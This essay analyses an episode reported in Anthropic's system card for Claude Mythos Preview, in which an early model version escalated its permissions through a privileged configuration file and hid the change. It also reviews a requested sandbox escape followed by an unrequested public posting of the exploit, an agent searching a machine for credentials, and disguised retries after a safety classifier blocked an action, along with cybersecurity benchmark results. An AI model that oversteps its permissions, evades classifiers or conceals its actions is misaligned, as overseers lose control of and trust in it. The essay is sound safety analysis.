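# An AI model's reported use of a privileged configuration file to escalate its permissions, and what it shows about autonomous capability

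## Agents, permissions and privileged files

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Mythos Preview reported that an early version of the model, which lacked permission to edit certain files, had placed code in a configuration file where it would run with rights the model should not have had. The model had also designed the code to disable itself afterwards, according to the report, which drew on an internal session of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Such cases interest people who work on AI safety because they are evidence of what a capable system does when a rule blocks it from finishing its task. Most of the mechanisms involved are ordinary computing and much older than language models.

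### How a coding agent works

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an *agent* when software around it turns some of that text into actions, so that it can work on a task over many steps. Its *tools* are the operations that the software will carry out when the model calls them, such as running a command, opening a file or changing a few lines in it.

A programmer might ask an agent to find out why a program crashes. The model writes a command that starts the program. The surrounding software runs the command on a real computer and adds the output, here an error message, to the model's input. The model then requests the file where the error arose, proposes a change and starts the program again. The sequence is not set in advance, because each step depends on the result of the last. The run continues until the model treats the task as done or something stops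 it.

If the computer blocks the agent from changing a file, the model receives the refusal as text, like any other input, and has to produce a next step. It can tell the user that it is stuck, try another legitimate approach, or look for a way around the refusal. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes an example of the last, adapted from the company's incident log, in which an agent ran into a login error partway through a task and, without asking anyone, began searching the machine for other credentials.

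These runs can be long. A user quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* started an agent at 10 p.m., and by 5 a.m. it had finished with three sets of code changes ready for review. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* says that the model, one of the company's newest, can work on an ill-defined engineering problem for days while coordinating hundreds of subordinate agents.

Claude models do this kind of work on a developer's computer through a program called Claude Code. In its original default setting, Claude Code asks the user to approve each command or file change. In auto mode, most of those decisions are made by a classifier, a separate model that checks proposed actions before they run and blocks any that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and an instruction to find a safer approach. After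 three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced the change for most individual and team plans from 14 August, reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. For a coding study, Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and slipped one plainly dangerous command into each session. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was measuring its own product. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that human approval is a weaker check than it sounds.

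### Permissions and configuration files

Most computers used for serious work have more than one account, some for people and others for background services. For each file, the operating system keeps *permissions*, rules that determine which accounts or programs may read, change or run it. Permissions protect privacy, since colleagues who share a machine should not be able to open each other's correspondence. They also limit damage, because a mistyped command or a malicious program in one account can harm only what that account can reach. An administrator's account can change nearly everything, so careful organisations use it as little as they can.

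Commands run by an agent, like other programs, normally have the rights of the account that started them. The agent can therefore change any file that the account can change, and its attempts to change other files fail even if the changes are sensible.

Anthropic's documents use the word "permission" both for the operating system's access rules and for the prompts in Claude Code, which can be confusing. "Approval" is a better word for the prompts, because a user's approval is separate from the account's rights. A user might approve an edit that the operating system blocks because the account has no right to that file. The account might also have the right to delete a folder that a sensible user would not let the agent delete. General approval for a task does not give an agent any additional rights on the machine.

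A *configuration file* contains settings that a program reads, often when it starts, to determine how it should behave. People can edit it to adjust the program without rewriting it. Many settings are trivial, such as the menu language or the folder for saved work. Others name something for the program to run, such as a second program to start whenever the first finishes a job. Anyone who can change a setting of that kind can choose what the program runs.

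Letting someone edit a program's settings is usually harmless. If the program runs with my own rights, it can do nothing for me that I could not do directly. Harm becomes possible when the program has more rights than the person who can edit its settings.

Suppose a clerk in a records office holds the keys to every cabinet and carries out whatever is written on the forms in a tray. Visitors may not open the cabinets, but the tray stands on the public side of the counter. A visitor adds a line to one of the forms, telling the clerk to replace a page in a record with an attached sheet, and the clerk does it. The locks worked as intended and the clerk followed instructions, but the tray was in the wrong place. Anyone who controls the forms controls the cabinets through the clerk, so the tray needed as much protection as the cabinets.

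A *privileged configuration file* is a settings file read by a program that has more rights than the user or agent who wants something done. If a less trusted party can change the file, and its settings can determine what the program runs, that party can use the program's rights. Such files are common, and most are safe because only an administrator can change them. But a large system may hold thousands of settings files, put there by different people over many years, and one that is easier to change than it should be can be enough to let a less trusted party gain those rights.

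*Privilege escalation* is the wider term for gaining rights on a computer system beyond those its owner granted. Ways of doing this include borrowing rights through a settings file, exploiting a programming error in a privileged program, and finding an administrator's password that was left exposed. In reports of cyberattacks, the term often means that an intruder took over the whole machine. It also covers finding an unauthorised way to edit a single protected file, which can be minor or serious depending on the file.

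An agent can also seek excessive permissions without a hostile instruction. Among the actions that auto mode stopped inside the company, Anthropic lists one in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. This would have granted the excessive rights through the official channel, without any trick, but the pattern is similar because the agent sought far more power than its task required.

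Some developers also run the whole agent in a *sandbox*, an enclosed environment that limits what the software inside it can reach, so that its mistakes don't affect anything outside. One example is a separate computer with no internet connection. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new ability the agent needs, and any task that requires the network weakens the isolation.

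### Training, snapshots and system cards

Anthropic trained Mythos Preview in the usual stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the text in a very large collection, and further training then turns it into an assistant. Much of that further training can be *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader (often an automatic one) scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. On a coding task, the score may depend only on whether the finished program passes its checks. In that case, a forbidden shortcut that passes gets the same score as an honest solution, unless the grader can tell them apart.

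*Visible reasoning* is text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or takes its next action. Developers read it, or have other models read it, for signs of what the model is about to do and why. It can leave things out, so it is only partial evidence of how an action came about. But it does seem to influence what the model does. Anthropic took records of real Claude Code sessions in which a model had done something destructive without proper authorisation, cut them off just before the destructive step, and had an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue from there many times. Written deliberation generally made the destructive step less likely.

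A *snapshot* is a version of a model saved at one point in its training. Staff may use an early snapshot for their daily work while training continues, and a later snapshot with the same name may behave differently. Anthropic's published results for Mythos Preview come from the final snapshot with safeguards in place, unless the company states otherwise. Its assessment of *alignment*, roughly how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend, also discusses earlier snapshots, including the one involved in the permissions episode.

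A *system card* is a document in which a developer reports a model's tested abilities, behaviour and risks. It has no fixed format. The one for Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages and includes cybersecurity tests, the alignment assessment, studies of the model's internal activity and a report by a clinical psychiatrist. Outside testers contributed some of the findings, but the developer wrote the card and chose what to include.

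### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

Early in training, Mythos Preview showed signs of being unusually capable. Anthropic was concerned enough to hold a 24-hour internal alignment review, its first for any model, before letting staff use it widely. The review was meant to provide some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. The first early version then went into internal use on 24 February 2026.

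The system card followed six weeks later, on 7 April. By then Anthropic had decided against a general release, largely because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. This decision did not follow from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic instead offered access, for cybersecurity work only, to a limited number of partner organisations that maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without releasing the model generally.

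For a short while, nothing Anthropic sold to the public could match Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, still fell short of it. In June, Anthropic offered its partners Claude Mythos 5 as an upgrade, describing it as "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" Mythos Preview in most cases. Alongside it, the company released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Fable 5 is the same underlying model, with safeguards that pass requests on cybersecurity, biology and some other subjects to a weaker one. Outside those subjects, the public could therefore buy abilities in June that Anthropic had withheld in April.

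Anthropic withdrew its new models, Fable and Mythos, under US government directives and later restored access (Gangwar, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, 2026). It had released version 5.1 of both by 1 September, with Fable again open to all and Mythos limited to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Version 5.2 of both followed on 9 November.

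Other companies also have newer models. Google has Gemini 4, and OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Direct comparisons with Mythos Preview are hard to find, but an indirect one is possible. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of difficult programming tasks, of 32.4% for Fable 5.1, 41.1% for a version of Gemini 4, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 49.1% for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.1 was an improvement on Fable 5, whose underlying model was in most cases at least as good as Mythos Preview. Several models on general sale in December 2026 are therefore very probably better at programming than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back in April.

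## What was reported, and how far it can be checked

Almost everything publicly known about the permissions episode comes from two paragraphs and two figures on pages 127 to 129 of the Mythos Preview system card. Anthropic took them from a Claude Code session inside the company. They appear in a section on rare cases in which an early version of the model broke a rule and then obscured what it had done.

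### The episode in Anthropic's account

The model needed to edit some files but did not have permission. It searched at length for a way around the restriction and eventually found a configuration file where it could insert code that would run "with privileges the model was not supposed to have". Anthropic does not say what else the model tried. The model's description of the plan included the word "sneaky".

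The model designed the code to disable itself after running. In a comment, a note for human readers that the computer ignores, it said this would keep later comparisons of the file clean. Anthropic accepts that this reason is technically plausible, since programmers often compare versions of a file and stray lines are a nuisance. It still treats the design as a cover-up, partly because of what its researchers found in the model's internal activity during the session.

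Anthropic writes in the main text that the code would disable itself, but in a caption that it would erase itself. The difference could matter because disabled code may remain in the file, where the next person to open it would see it.

The figures reproduce two excerpts from the transcript, which records what the model wrote and what the computer returned. One comes from the planning stage and the other contains the clean-up code. For the rest of the session, readers have only Anthropic's summary.

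### What Anthropic has not published

Anthropic has not published the task or the user's instructions, which is probably the most important gap. Without them, readers can't tell whether the model defied a person's instruction not to touch the files or treated an unexplained refusal from the operating system as one more fault to fix. Anthropic does mention warnings in some other incidents. When a researcher asked an early version to end one evaluation job, it ended every similar job on the server despite specific instructions to be careful. Anthropic mentions no warning in the permissions episode, but there may have been one that the summary left out.

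It is also unclear why the files were off limits. Someone may have protected them on purpose, or the session may have started with too few rights for the job. Through monitoring, Anthropic found that the model most often tried to get around restrictions when it lacked the access its task required, or when a bug or an outage blocked it. If the restriction was accidental, the model would still not have been entitled to bypass it, but the episode would look less like an attempt to defeat a deliberate safeguard.

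Anthropic identifies the model only as an earlier version. The session very probably took place in the six weeks between the model's release to staff and the card's publication. Anthropic changed the model's training several times to address incidents like this, so if readers knew the exact snapshot, they could tell whether the behaviour came before or after a given correction.

How the session came to light is also unknown. Anthropic has an automated system that reads records of internal sessions afterwards and passes suspicious ones to researchers. But Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion report published on the same day as the card, says that transcripts of this general sort were "often flagged independently" of that system. The user may have noticed something odd, or a colleague may have come across the altered file. It would be mildly reassuring if the monitoring caught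 the session, but if someone found it by chance, other such sessions may have gone unnoticed.

Anthropic also does not say whether a person or auto mode was approving the model's actions, whether or how the protected files changed, whether anyone had to repair the result, or what the model told the user when it finished. The full transcript would probably answer most of these questions.

### A probable second description

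In section 4.1.1 of the card, Anthropic lists three cases in which early versions took actions they seemed to recognise as forbidden and then tried to conceal them. In one, the model came across the exact answer to an estimation problem through a prohibited method, then made sure its submission was not suspiciously accurate. In another, it found an exploit for editing files it had no permission to edit, then kept its changes out of the version history, the record of changes to a project's files. In the third, auto mode blocked it from starting a process with elevated rights. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, but disguised the request and tried again, and auto mode blocked that attempt too.

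The later part of the card analyses two cover-ups in detail. One is clearly the estimation problem. The other is the permissions episode, which is probably the same event as the version-history case, since both involve protected files, an exploit for editing them, and precautions about what someone comparing the files later would find.

Anthropic never says that the two descriptions refer to the same incident, however. Elsewhere in section 4.1.1, it mentions early versions editing files without permission in other contexts, so the model did this kind of thing more than once. The descriptions also differ slightly, since the precaution is built into the code in the detailed account, while in the shorter one the model makes "further interventions" after finding the exploit. If both describe the same incident, the public also knows that the precautions kept the changes out of a project's version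 history. If they describe different incidents, early versions concealed edits to protected files at least twice.

### Instructed, elicited and spontaneous episodes

Reports of AI models getting past restrictions often mix events that are evidence of different things. In an *instructed* episode, somebody tells the model to break out or get around a restriction. In an *elicited* episode, testers build a situation to see whether the model will misbehave, without telling it to. A *spontaneous* episode happens during other work, with nobody trying to provoke it.

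Anthropic's coding test with impossible tasks produces elicited episodes. The researchers give the model programming problems that have no honest solution and measure how often it cheats. (Anthropic itself uses "elicited" more loosely, and applies it to a case in which the model followed an explicit request.)

An instructed episode is good evidence of ability but very weak evidence of what a model does unprompted. An elicited episode is better evidence of readiness to misbehave, but the testers chose the temptation and the model may detect the test. Anthropic looked in Mythos Preview's internal activity and text for signs that it was treating a situation as an evaluation. It found them in 7.6% of the model's turns in a filtered set of automated audits, and in roughly 0.3% of turns in a sample of internal Claude Code sessions. Spontaneous episodes largely avoid the problem of test detection,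 but nobody controlled the conditions, so it is hard to tell which conditions mattered.

As far as outsiders can tell, the permissions episode was spontaneous. Anthropic reports no instruction to get around the permissions and no test built to tempt the model into doing so. It also writes that the 24-hour review before internal release missed the most concerning behaviours it saw, which emerged only in monitored internal use afterwards. A little doubt remains because staff who work with a new model also try it out, and an employee may have locked a file to see what the model would do, which would make the episode elicited. Nothing in the card suggests this, but ruling it out would require seeing the user's instructions.

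In the most famous incident in the card, the model was following instructions for at least most of the episode. During behavioural testing, Anthropic gave an early version of the model a secured sandbox computer that was supposed to reach only a few approved online services. A simulated user, played by another AI model, told it to try to escape and to find a way to send a message to the researcher in charge. The model developed what Anthropic calls a "moderately sophisticated multi-step exploit", gained broad access to the internet and emailed the researcher, who was eating a sandwich in a park at the time.

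Without being asked, the model then posted details of its exploit on several public but hard-to-find websites, apparently to demonstrate its success. The escape was limited. The sandbox was separate from the computers that ran the model, and the model did not show that it could reach its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or any of Anthropic's internal systems.

The AI Incident Database created *Incident 1613* (2026) on 30 July. The entry rightly covers only the public posting and expressly leaves out the escape and the email, because the model had instructions for both. Wiblin (2026), in *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, also says that the escape was requested but the posting was not.

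Other writers were less careful. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, cite the escape as an instance of reckless, deceptive and unauthorised behaviour, and omit that the user had asked for it. Landymore, in *Anthropic Warns That "Reckless" Claude Mythos Escaped a Sandbox Environment During Testing*, reports the request, but then says the version-history case happened "throughout the testing", and a reader would naturally assume that both happened in the same laboratory. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* lists the permissions episode itself among "internal tests", and reports that researchers "caught" it and that the model "proceeded to lie about it". Anthropic's account describes a comment in some code, with a reason that might be true. It does not mention researchers catching the episode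 or the model answering a question falsely.

Anthropic is partly to blame. In its list in section 4.1.1, it describes the cover-ups as having occurred "during internal testing", and it makes clear only in the later section that the transcripts came from Claude Code sessions.

The card describes two separate incidents. In one, a model that had been instructed to get out reached the internet and afterwards publicized its method. In the other, a model trying to edit files in an internal session obscured its changes. The card does not report a model under test breaking out on its own initiative, reaching the internet and hiding the evidence. That account comes from combining the two incidents.

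The same technique can appear in more than one category, because the categories classify episodes. During training, Mythos Preview occasionally got around network restrictions, without being asked, to download material that let it shortcut a task. Anthropic notes that the technique matched the one in the requested escape.

### The suspicion of hype

Anthropic chose this session, decided which lines to print and interpreted them, and it has an interest in how people see the model. Elsewhere in the card, it attributed a quotation to Mythos Preview that came from Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. Anthropic removed the quotation the day after publication and announced the correction itself, but readers cannot find a similar error in the permissions episode.

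The best-known sceptical response, Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, appeared about a week after the announcement. Newport, a computer scientist and writer, addresses Anthropic's claims about finding security flaws but not the permissions episode. He argues that language models had been finding and exploiting such flaws for years, and that Anthropic had reported more than 500 discoveries with Opus 4.6. A rise from 66.6% to 83.1% on a cybersecurity benchmark looked to him like steady progress. He also cites experiments in which small, cheap models found some of the same flaws. He concludes that people should discount AI companies' claims almost entirely until they are independently verified.

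The small-model evidence is weaker than Newport suggests. A reader commented below the article that the experimenters had given those models the faulty piece of code, often with hints, whereas Mythos Preview had to search whole programs. The reader quoted the experimenters' report, which acknowledges this. Newport's general rule does not depend on that evidence. Applied strictly, it would rule out the permissions episode, because no outsider has published a check of it.

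A related objection concerns commentators more than companies. A model release represents billions of dollars of spending and the hope of more investment, so the accompanying documents deserve the same caution as advertising. They may still be true, but a commentator who repeats them without analysis spreads the advertising. Critics have made this complaint about Wiblin's account, and it is partly fair regarding the model's abilities. He reports that Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 72% of the time, against 1% for Opus 4.6. He omits Anthropic's disclosure that almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which the browser's makers had since repaired. He also infers that the model could probably break out of any software sandbox, though he admits that Anthropic does not say this directly. In one external test described in the card, the model found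 no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

Wiblin's account of the cover-ups, however, stays close to the source. He says that an early version took reckless actions it had been told not to take and then tried to hide them, and that later versions almost completely stopped doing this. So the complaint about credulous reading gives little reason to doubt this part of the story. The more serious worry is that Anthropic may have had a motive to exaggerate it.

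Much of the surrounding text is awkward for Anthropic, which admits that it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first gave them to its staff, and that its new review missed the worst behaviour. Critics have drawn on such admissions. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites Anthropic's disclosure that a technical error had exposed about 8% of the model's visible reasoning to the code that scored it during training. This could teach a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. The article treats the error as evidence of poor safety practice, and its author thanks Anthropic for reporting it.

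An embarrassing disclosure can also be promotional. A model that can get past file permissions is impressive, and Landymore suggests that Anthropic's restraint over Mythos Preview helps present the company as the trusted steward of a uniquely dangerous technology. But a promotional motive explains why Anthropic chose this episode and how it framed it much better than it explains why Anthropic would have invented it. Anthropic was announcing thousands of serious software flaws the same day, which was far better publicity than two paragraphs deep in a technical document. Inventing the session would also have meant fabricating a transcript, which colleagues could have discovered.

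In *Claude Mythos*, a long commentary on the card, Zvi takes Anthropic's word for its claims because the company had publicly demonstrated numerous security flaws, the largest technology firms were cooperating with it, and a bluff would quickly have backfired. The first two reasons support the cybersecurity claims but offer little support for the account of the permissions episode, because no partner company could watch an internal session. The third supports that account only weakly, since a misleading summary of an unpublished transcript would be much harder to expose than a false claim about a browser.

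Some critics think that Anthropic made too little of incidents like this. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complains, in an exchange that Zvi reproduces, that Anthropic repeatedly praises the model's alignment in the card when the incidents are warnings of something deeply wrong inside it. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who had worked on the text, defended it as fairly frank, but added that earlier drafts were blunter about how inadequate the company's safety processes would be for superintelligent systems. Editing seems to have made the card more reassuring, at least on that subject, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic was simply trying to frighten readers.

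It is reasonable to accept the outline of the session with more confidence than the interpretation. A transcript would directly record the missing permission, the inserted code and its self-disabling design. "Covering up" is Anthropic's judgement of what those actions amounted to.

### Outside access

METR, an organisation that independently evaluates AI models, had some access to Anthropic during the relevant weeks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March, a period that includes the first three weeks of wide internal use of Mythos Preview. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited visible reasoning, along with confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. The companies had no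 right to approve the public report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier arrangements.

According to METR, any company could leave silently before approving the release of its confidential information, and the public might then never have learned that it took part. Companies could also redact or anonymise that information. METR disclosed a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were left out without notice. It also omitted some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR says its dependence on good relations with the companies affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions along the way, but it stands by its conclusions.

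Under these terms, METR's involvement makes it harder for Anthropic to misdescribe its models' general behaviour without outsiders noticing, but it does not corroborate the permissions episode. METR does not mention the session in the report's executive summary, and access to a model does not by itself include access to the transcript of an earlier version's session.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue compiled for the same project, lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. The 13 cases from the Mythos Preview card are not independent confirmation, because METR found the public cases by having an AI agent search published documents and so relied on Anthropic's descriptions of those 13. METR excluded tests designed to provoke misbehaviour and believes that most of the cases it took from public documents occurred in real use, which fits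 the classification of the permissions episode as spontaneous. It warns that some incidents are hard to grade because the public material on them is very limited, and that it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies failed to report or notice.

Investigators had much closer access to some later incidents. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. METR (2026) reported in August that two of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research had spent six days on OpenAI's premises trying to form their own understanding of what the agents had done. Anthropic similarly agreed to let METR independently investigate four incidents in which Claude had an unintended connection to the open internet during cybersecurity evaluations. METR's access was to be wide and include transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. There is no public sign of such an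 investigation into the permissions episode.

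## What abilities the episode demonstrates

The permissions episode required some ability, but one reported success isn't enough to establish how much or what kind. Anthropic and others also tested the model's hacking skill directly, under much better controlled conditions than are possible in a working session, and their results are a standard for judging the episode.

### One success and four claims

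A model's *capability* is what it can do when it tries. An exact statement of a capability specifies the task, the tools the model has, how much work it may do before it must stop, and how often it succeeds. The success rate matters because "can" covers both rare and reliable success. Most adults can sink a thirty-foot putt if they have all afternoon, and so can a professional golfer, but the professional will sink a larger share of attempts.

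The session by itself supports only the claim that the model got around a file permission once. It does not establish that the model can do so reliably or on well-defended systems, or that no earlier model could have done it, though someone who cites the episode as proof of the model's abilities might mean any of these.

This episode alone can't establish how reliably the model gets past such blocks, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how often it met a similar one and failed to get past it. A model with a 1% chance of getting past a certain kind of block in any one session would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 sessions (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Anthropic's staff ran a great many Claude Code sessions, and this one became public because of what happened in it.

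In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic describe a search for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They ran the model about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw, which was 27 years old, cost under $50. They point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

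The session is also weak evidence of how a model would do against well-defended systems. The model's success suggests that something on the machine was easier to change than it should have been, and Anthropic mentions no one watching for an intrusion and trying to stop it. To show that earlier models couldn't do the same, Anthropic would have had to put them in the same position many times and see them fail. It reports no such trial for this session.

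### The abilities the model used

The easiest part for the model was recognising that it lacked permission. It had to distinguish this from other errors, such as a misspelt file name, which call for different responses. This is a basic system administration skill that people learn within a month of looking after a shared computer.

The model then carried out what Anthropic calls an extended search for workarounds, which took persistence more than knowledge. A person might get bored or ask a colleague for access, but an agent can continue until its computing budget runs out, provided it keeps track of what it has tried. Persistence can make up for a good deal of skill, since an agent that tries forty mediocre ideas may do as well as one that has a single good idea. Anthropic does not say how many attempts the model made, so outsiders can't tell how much of its success came from persistence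 rather than insight.

Of the abilities the episode demonstrates, knowing that a settings file can grant permissions comes closest to specialist knowledge. Experienced administrators rely on this principle whenever they tell a background service what to run, and it very probably appeared many times in the model's training text. Recognizing that a particular file on a particular machine can be exploited is harder, and companies pay security testers to do it, but the model still seems to have matched a known kind of weakness to local details. Anthropic doesn't mention the model finding a previously unknown software flaw, which would have been much rarer.

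The plan also had several steps, each of which is ordinary programming on its own. Long plans are difficult because one mistake can ruin the rest, and because an agent has to keep track of its goal while it handles details. This plan does not look especially long, although Anthropic has not published every step.

In its comment about keeping later comparisons clean, the model predicted what someone would see when comparing two versions of the file. Programmers make this prediction every day, so it also draws on ordinary knowledge, along with some ability to work out what another person will notice. The plan, the comment and the word "sneaky" all remained in the transcript, and Anthropic reports no attempt to change or hide them, so either the model's foresight was limited or the model did not use all of it.

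An experienced system administrator could probably have done everything in the episode, though most would have asked for access instead.

### Results on hacking tests

One section of Anthropic's card covers the model's ability to attack software and networks. The least demanding test in that section, Cybench, is a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a competitor breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic ran 35 of them ten times each, and Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt. The test cannot distinguish between models that all score perfectly, and Anthropic no longer considers it informative.

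In CyberGym, a model receives a general description of a known flaw in a real open-source project and has to reproduce the flaw. With one attempt at each of 1,507 tasks, Mythos Preview scored 0.83, against 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.65 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newport saw this rise as steady progress, and on this test his view is reasonable.

The gap is far wider on a test of writing an *exploit*, which turns a flaw into something an attacker can use. Anthropic had worked with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, to repair a batch of flaws in version 147, and then made the old version into a test. The model had five attempts starting from each of 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had found, or 250 attempts in all. To succeed, it had to pick out a usable flaw and write an exploit that read a secret and copied it to another folder. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview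 wrote working exploits in 181 attempts (72%) and gained partial control in 29 more. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. A single published success from each model, without the totals, would not have shown this difference.

Anthropic ran this test without the browser's sandbox and its other defences, so these exploits alone would not have taken over a real user's computer. Two flaws accounted for nearly all the successes, but Mythos Preview still did better than its predecessors when Anthropic removed the crashes that came from them. In total, it could exploit four distinct flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

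Outside testers tried an early snapshot of the model on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials. It completed an attack on a simulated corporate network that no other frontier model had completed, and that the testers estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. This test is the closest of all the tests to the permissions episode, because an attacker on such a network advances by finding things that somebody has set up badly. The testers also found the model highly capable of using known flaws or misconfigurations to escape its own sandbox.

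Anthropic does not name these testers, but *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a very similar exercise. AISI built a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which it estimates would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 never finished, but it averaged 16 steps. Counting only completed attacks would make the ability look entirely new, even though the older model was already completing half the steps on average.

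*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers were most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into partial footholds and combine those into complete attacks. The permissions episode involved some combining of steps, but on a much smaller scale.

### Failures and defended systems

The outside testers also had a range that simulated operational technology (the computers that control industrial machinery), and the model could not complete it. The same testers ran the test in which the model found no new way out of an up-to-date sandbox.

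The industrial result is probably out of date. The model also failed to complete AISI's industrial range in April, though AISI noted that it got stuck on the conventional computing parts, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the industrial range in three of ten attempts and the corporate one in six of ten. Failures depend on the token budget as well as the version. In April, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text a model reads and writes) per attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit.

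Mythos Preview looks more reliable on shorter, self-contained tasks. AISI has six that it expects to take a human expert at least eight hours, and the model completed all six on every attempt, even with a budget of only 2.5 million tokens. Six tasks is a small sample, and AISI had timed few people on them. Still, a claim of reliability needs repeated trials like these, and the permissions episode doesn't provide them.

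The sandbox failure is more relevant to the episode, because it suggests that the model depended on weaknesses other people had left behind. However, it does not establish a firm limit on the model's abilities. Carlini and colleagues describe a browser exploit in which Mythos Preview combined four flaws and escaped two layers of sandboxing. They also report that it found a flaw in software for running virtual machines, which are simulated computers that should stay isolated from the real one, but could not produce a working exploit for it.

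A "well-defended" system can be a program that experts have searched for mistakes for years, or a network that people watch and will defend against an attack. Mythos Preview did well against the first kind. The ranges provide almost no evidence about the second, because they had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that it cannot say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

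Skill on a cyber range carries over to real systems at least sometimes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the four incidents in which Claude had an unintended internet connection during evaluations. The models had instructions that described a simulation, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. One of the models was an early version of Opus 4.6, in January 2026, so Mythos Preview was not the first Claude model able to break into a real system.

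### Earlier and later models

How much an older model could have done also depends on its *harness*, the software that surrounds a model and supplies its tools and instructions. In *Mythos*, an article for the security-training organisation SANS, O'Connor and Roccia argue that earlier models could already do all of this with a good harness, and that Mythos Preview mainly reduced the engineering required. They had no first-hand access to Mythos Preview. Their best evidence is that a research team found ten previously unknown flaws in Google's Chrome browser using a mid-range model with downloadable weights in a purpose-built harness. They also cite ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into exploits, on which Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 of 898 cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 120.

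Anthropic reran much the same Firefox experiment with the newer model, and the successes rose from two to 181, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that little changed. A better harness might have narrowed that gap. But O'Connor and Roccia's concession about engineering matters more for the permissions episode, because nobody had built a harness for getting around file permissions. The model was working in Claude Code, a general programming tool. If its main advance was needing less help, one would expect the advance to appear there.

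Newer models have outscored Mythos Preview. In its September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts on the Firefox test, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic had dropped CyberGym because models were scoring too close to the maximum. It now also uses ExploitBench, which consists of 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, with several of the usual defences switched on. Mythos 5.1 wrote complete exploits in 222 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench.

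Anthropic still placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two tiers of cyber risk, and wrote that it had "yet to see novel offensive capability". It calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company found this model better at discovering flaws but less inclined to escape from sandboxes in controlled tests, so a model's skill can evidently increase while its inclination to escape decreases.

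### What the episode adds to the tests

The episode demonstrates no technical ability beyond what the test results show. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote privilege-escalation exploits for Linux and other operating systems on its own, some of which used subtle timing errors in the systems' code. Gaining rights through a settings file is easier than writing such exploits. They also write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for this work, and that the ability came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. If so, it is unsurprising that a model this good at programming had the skills the episode required.

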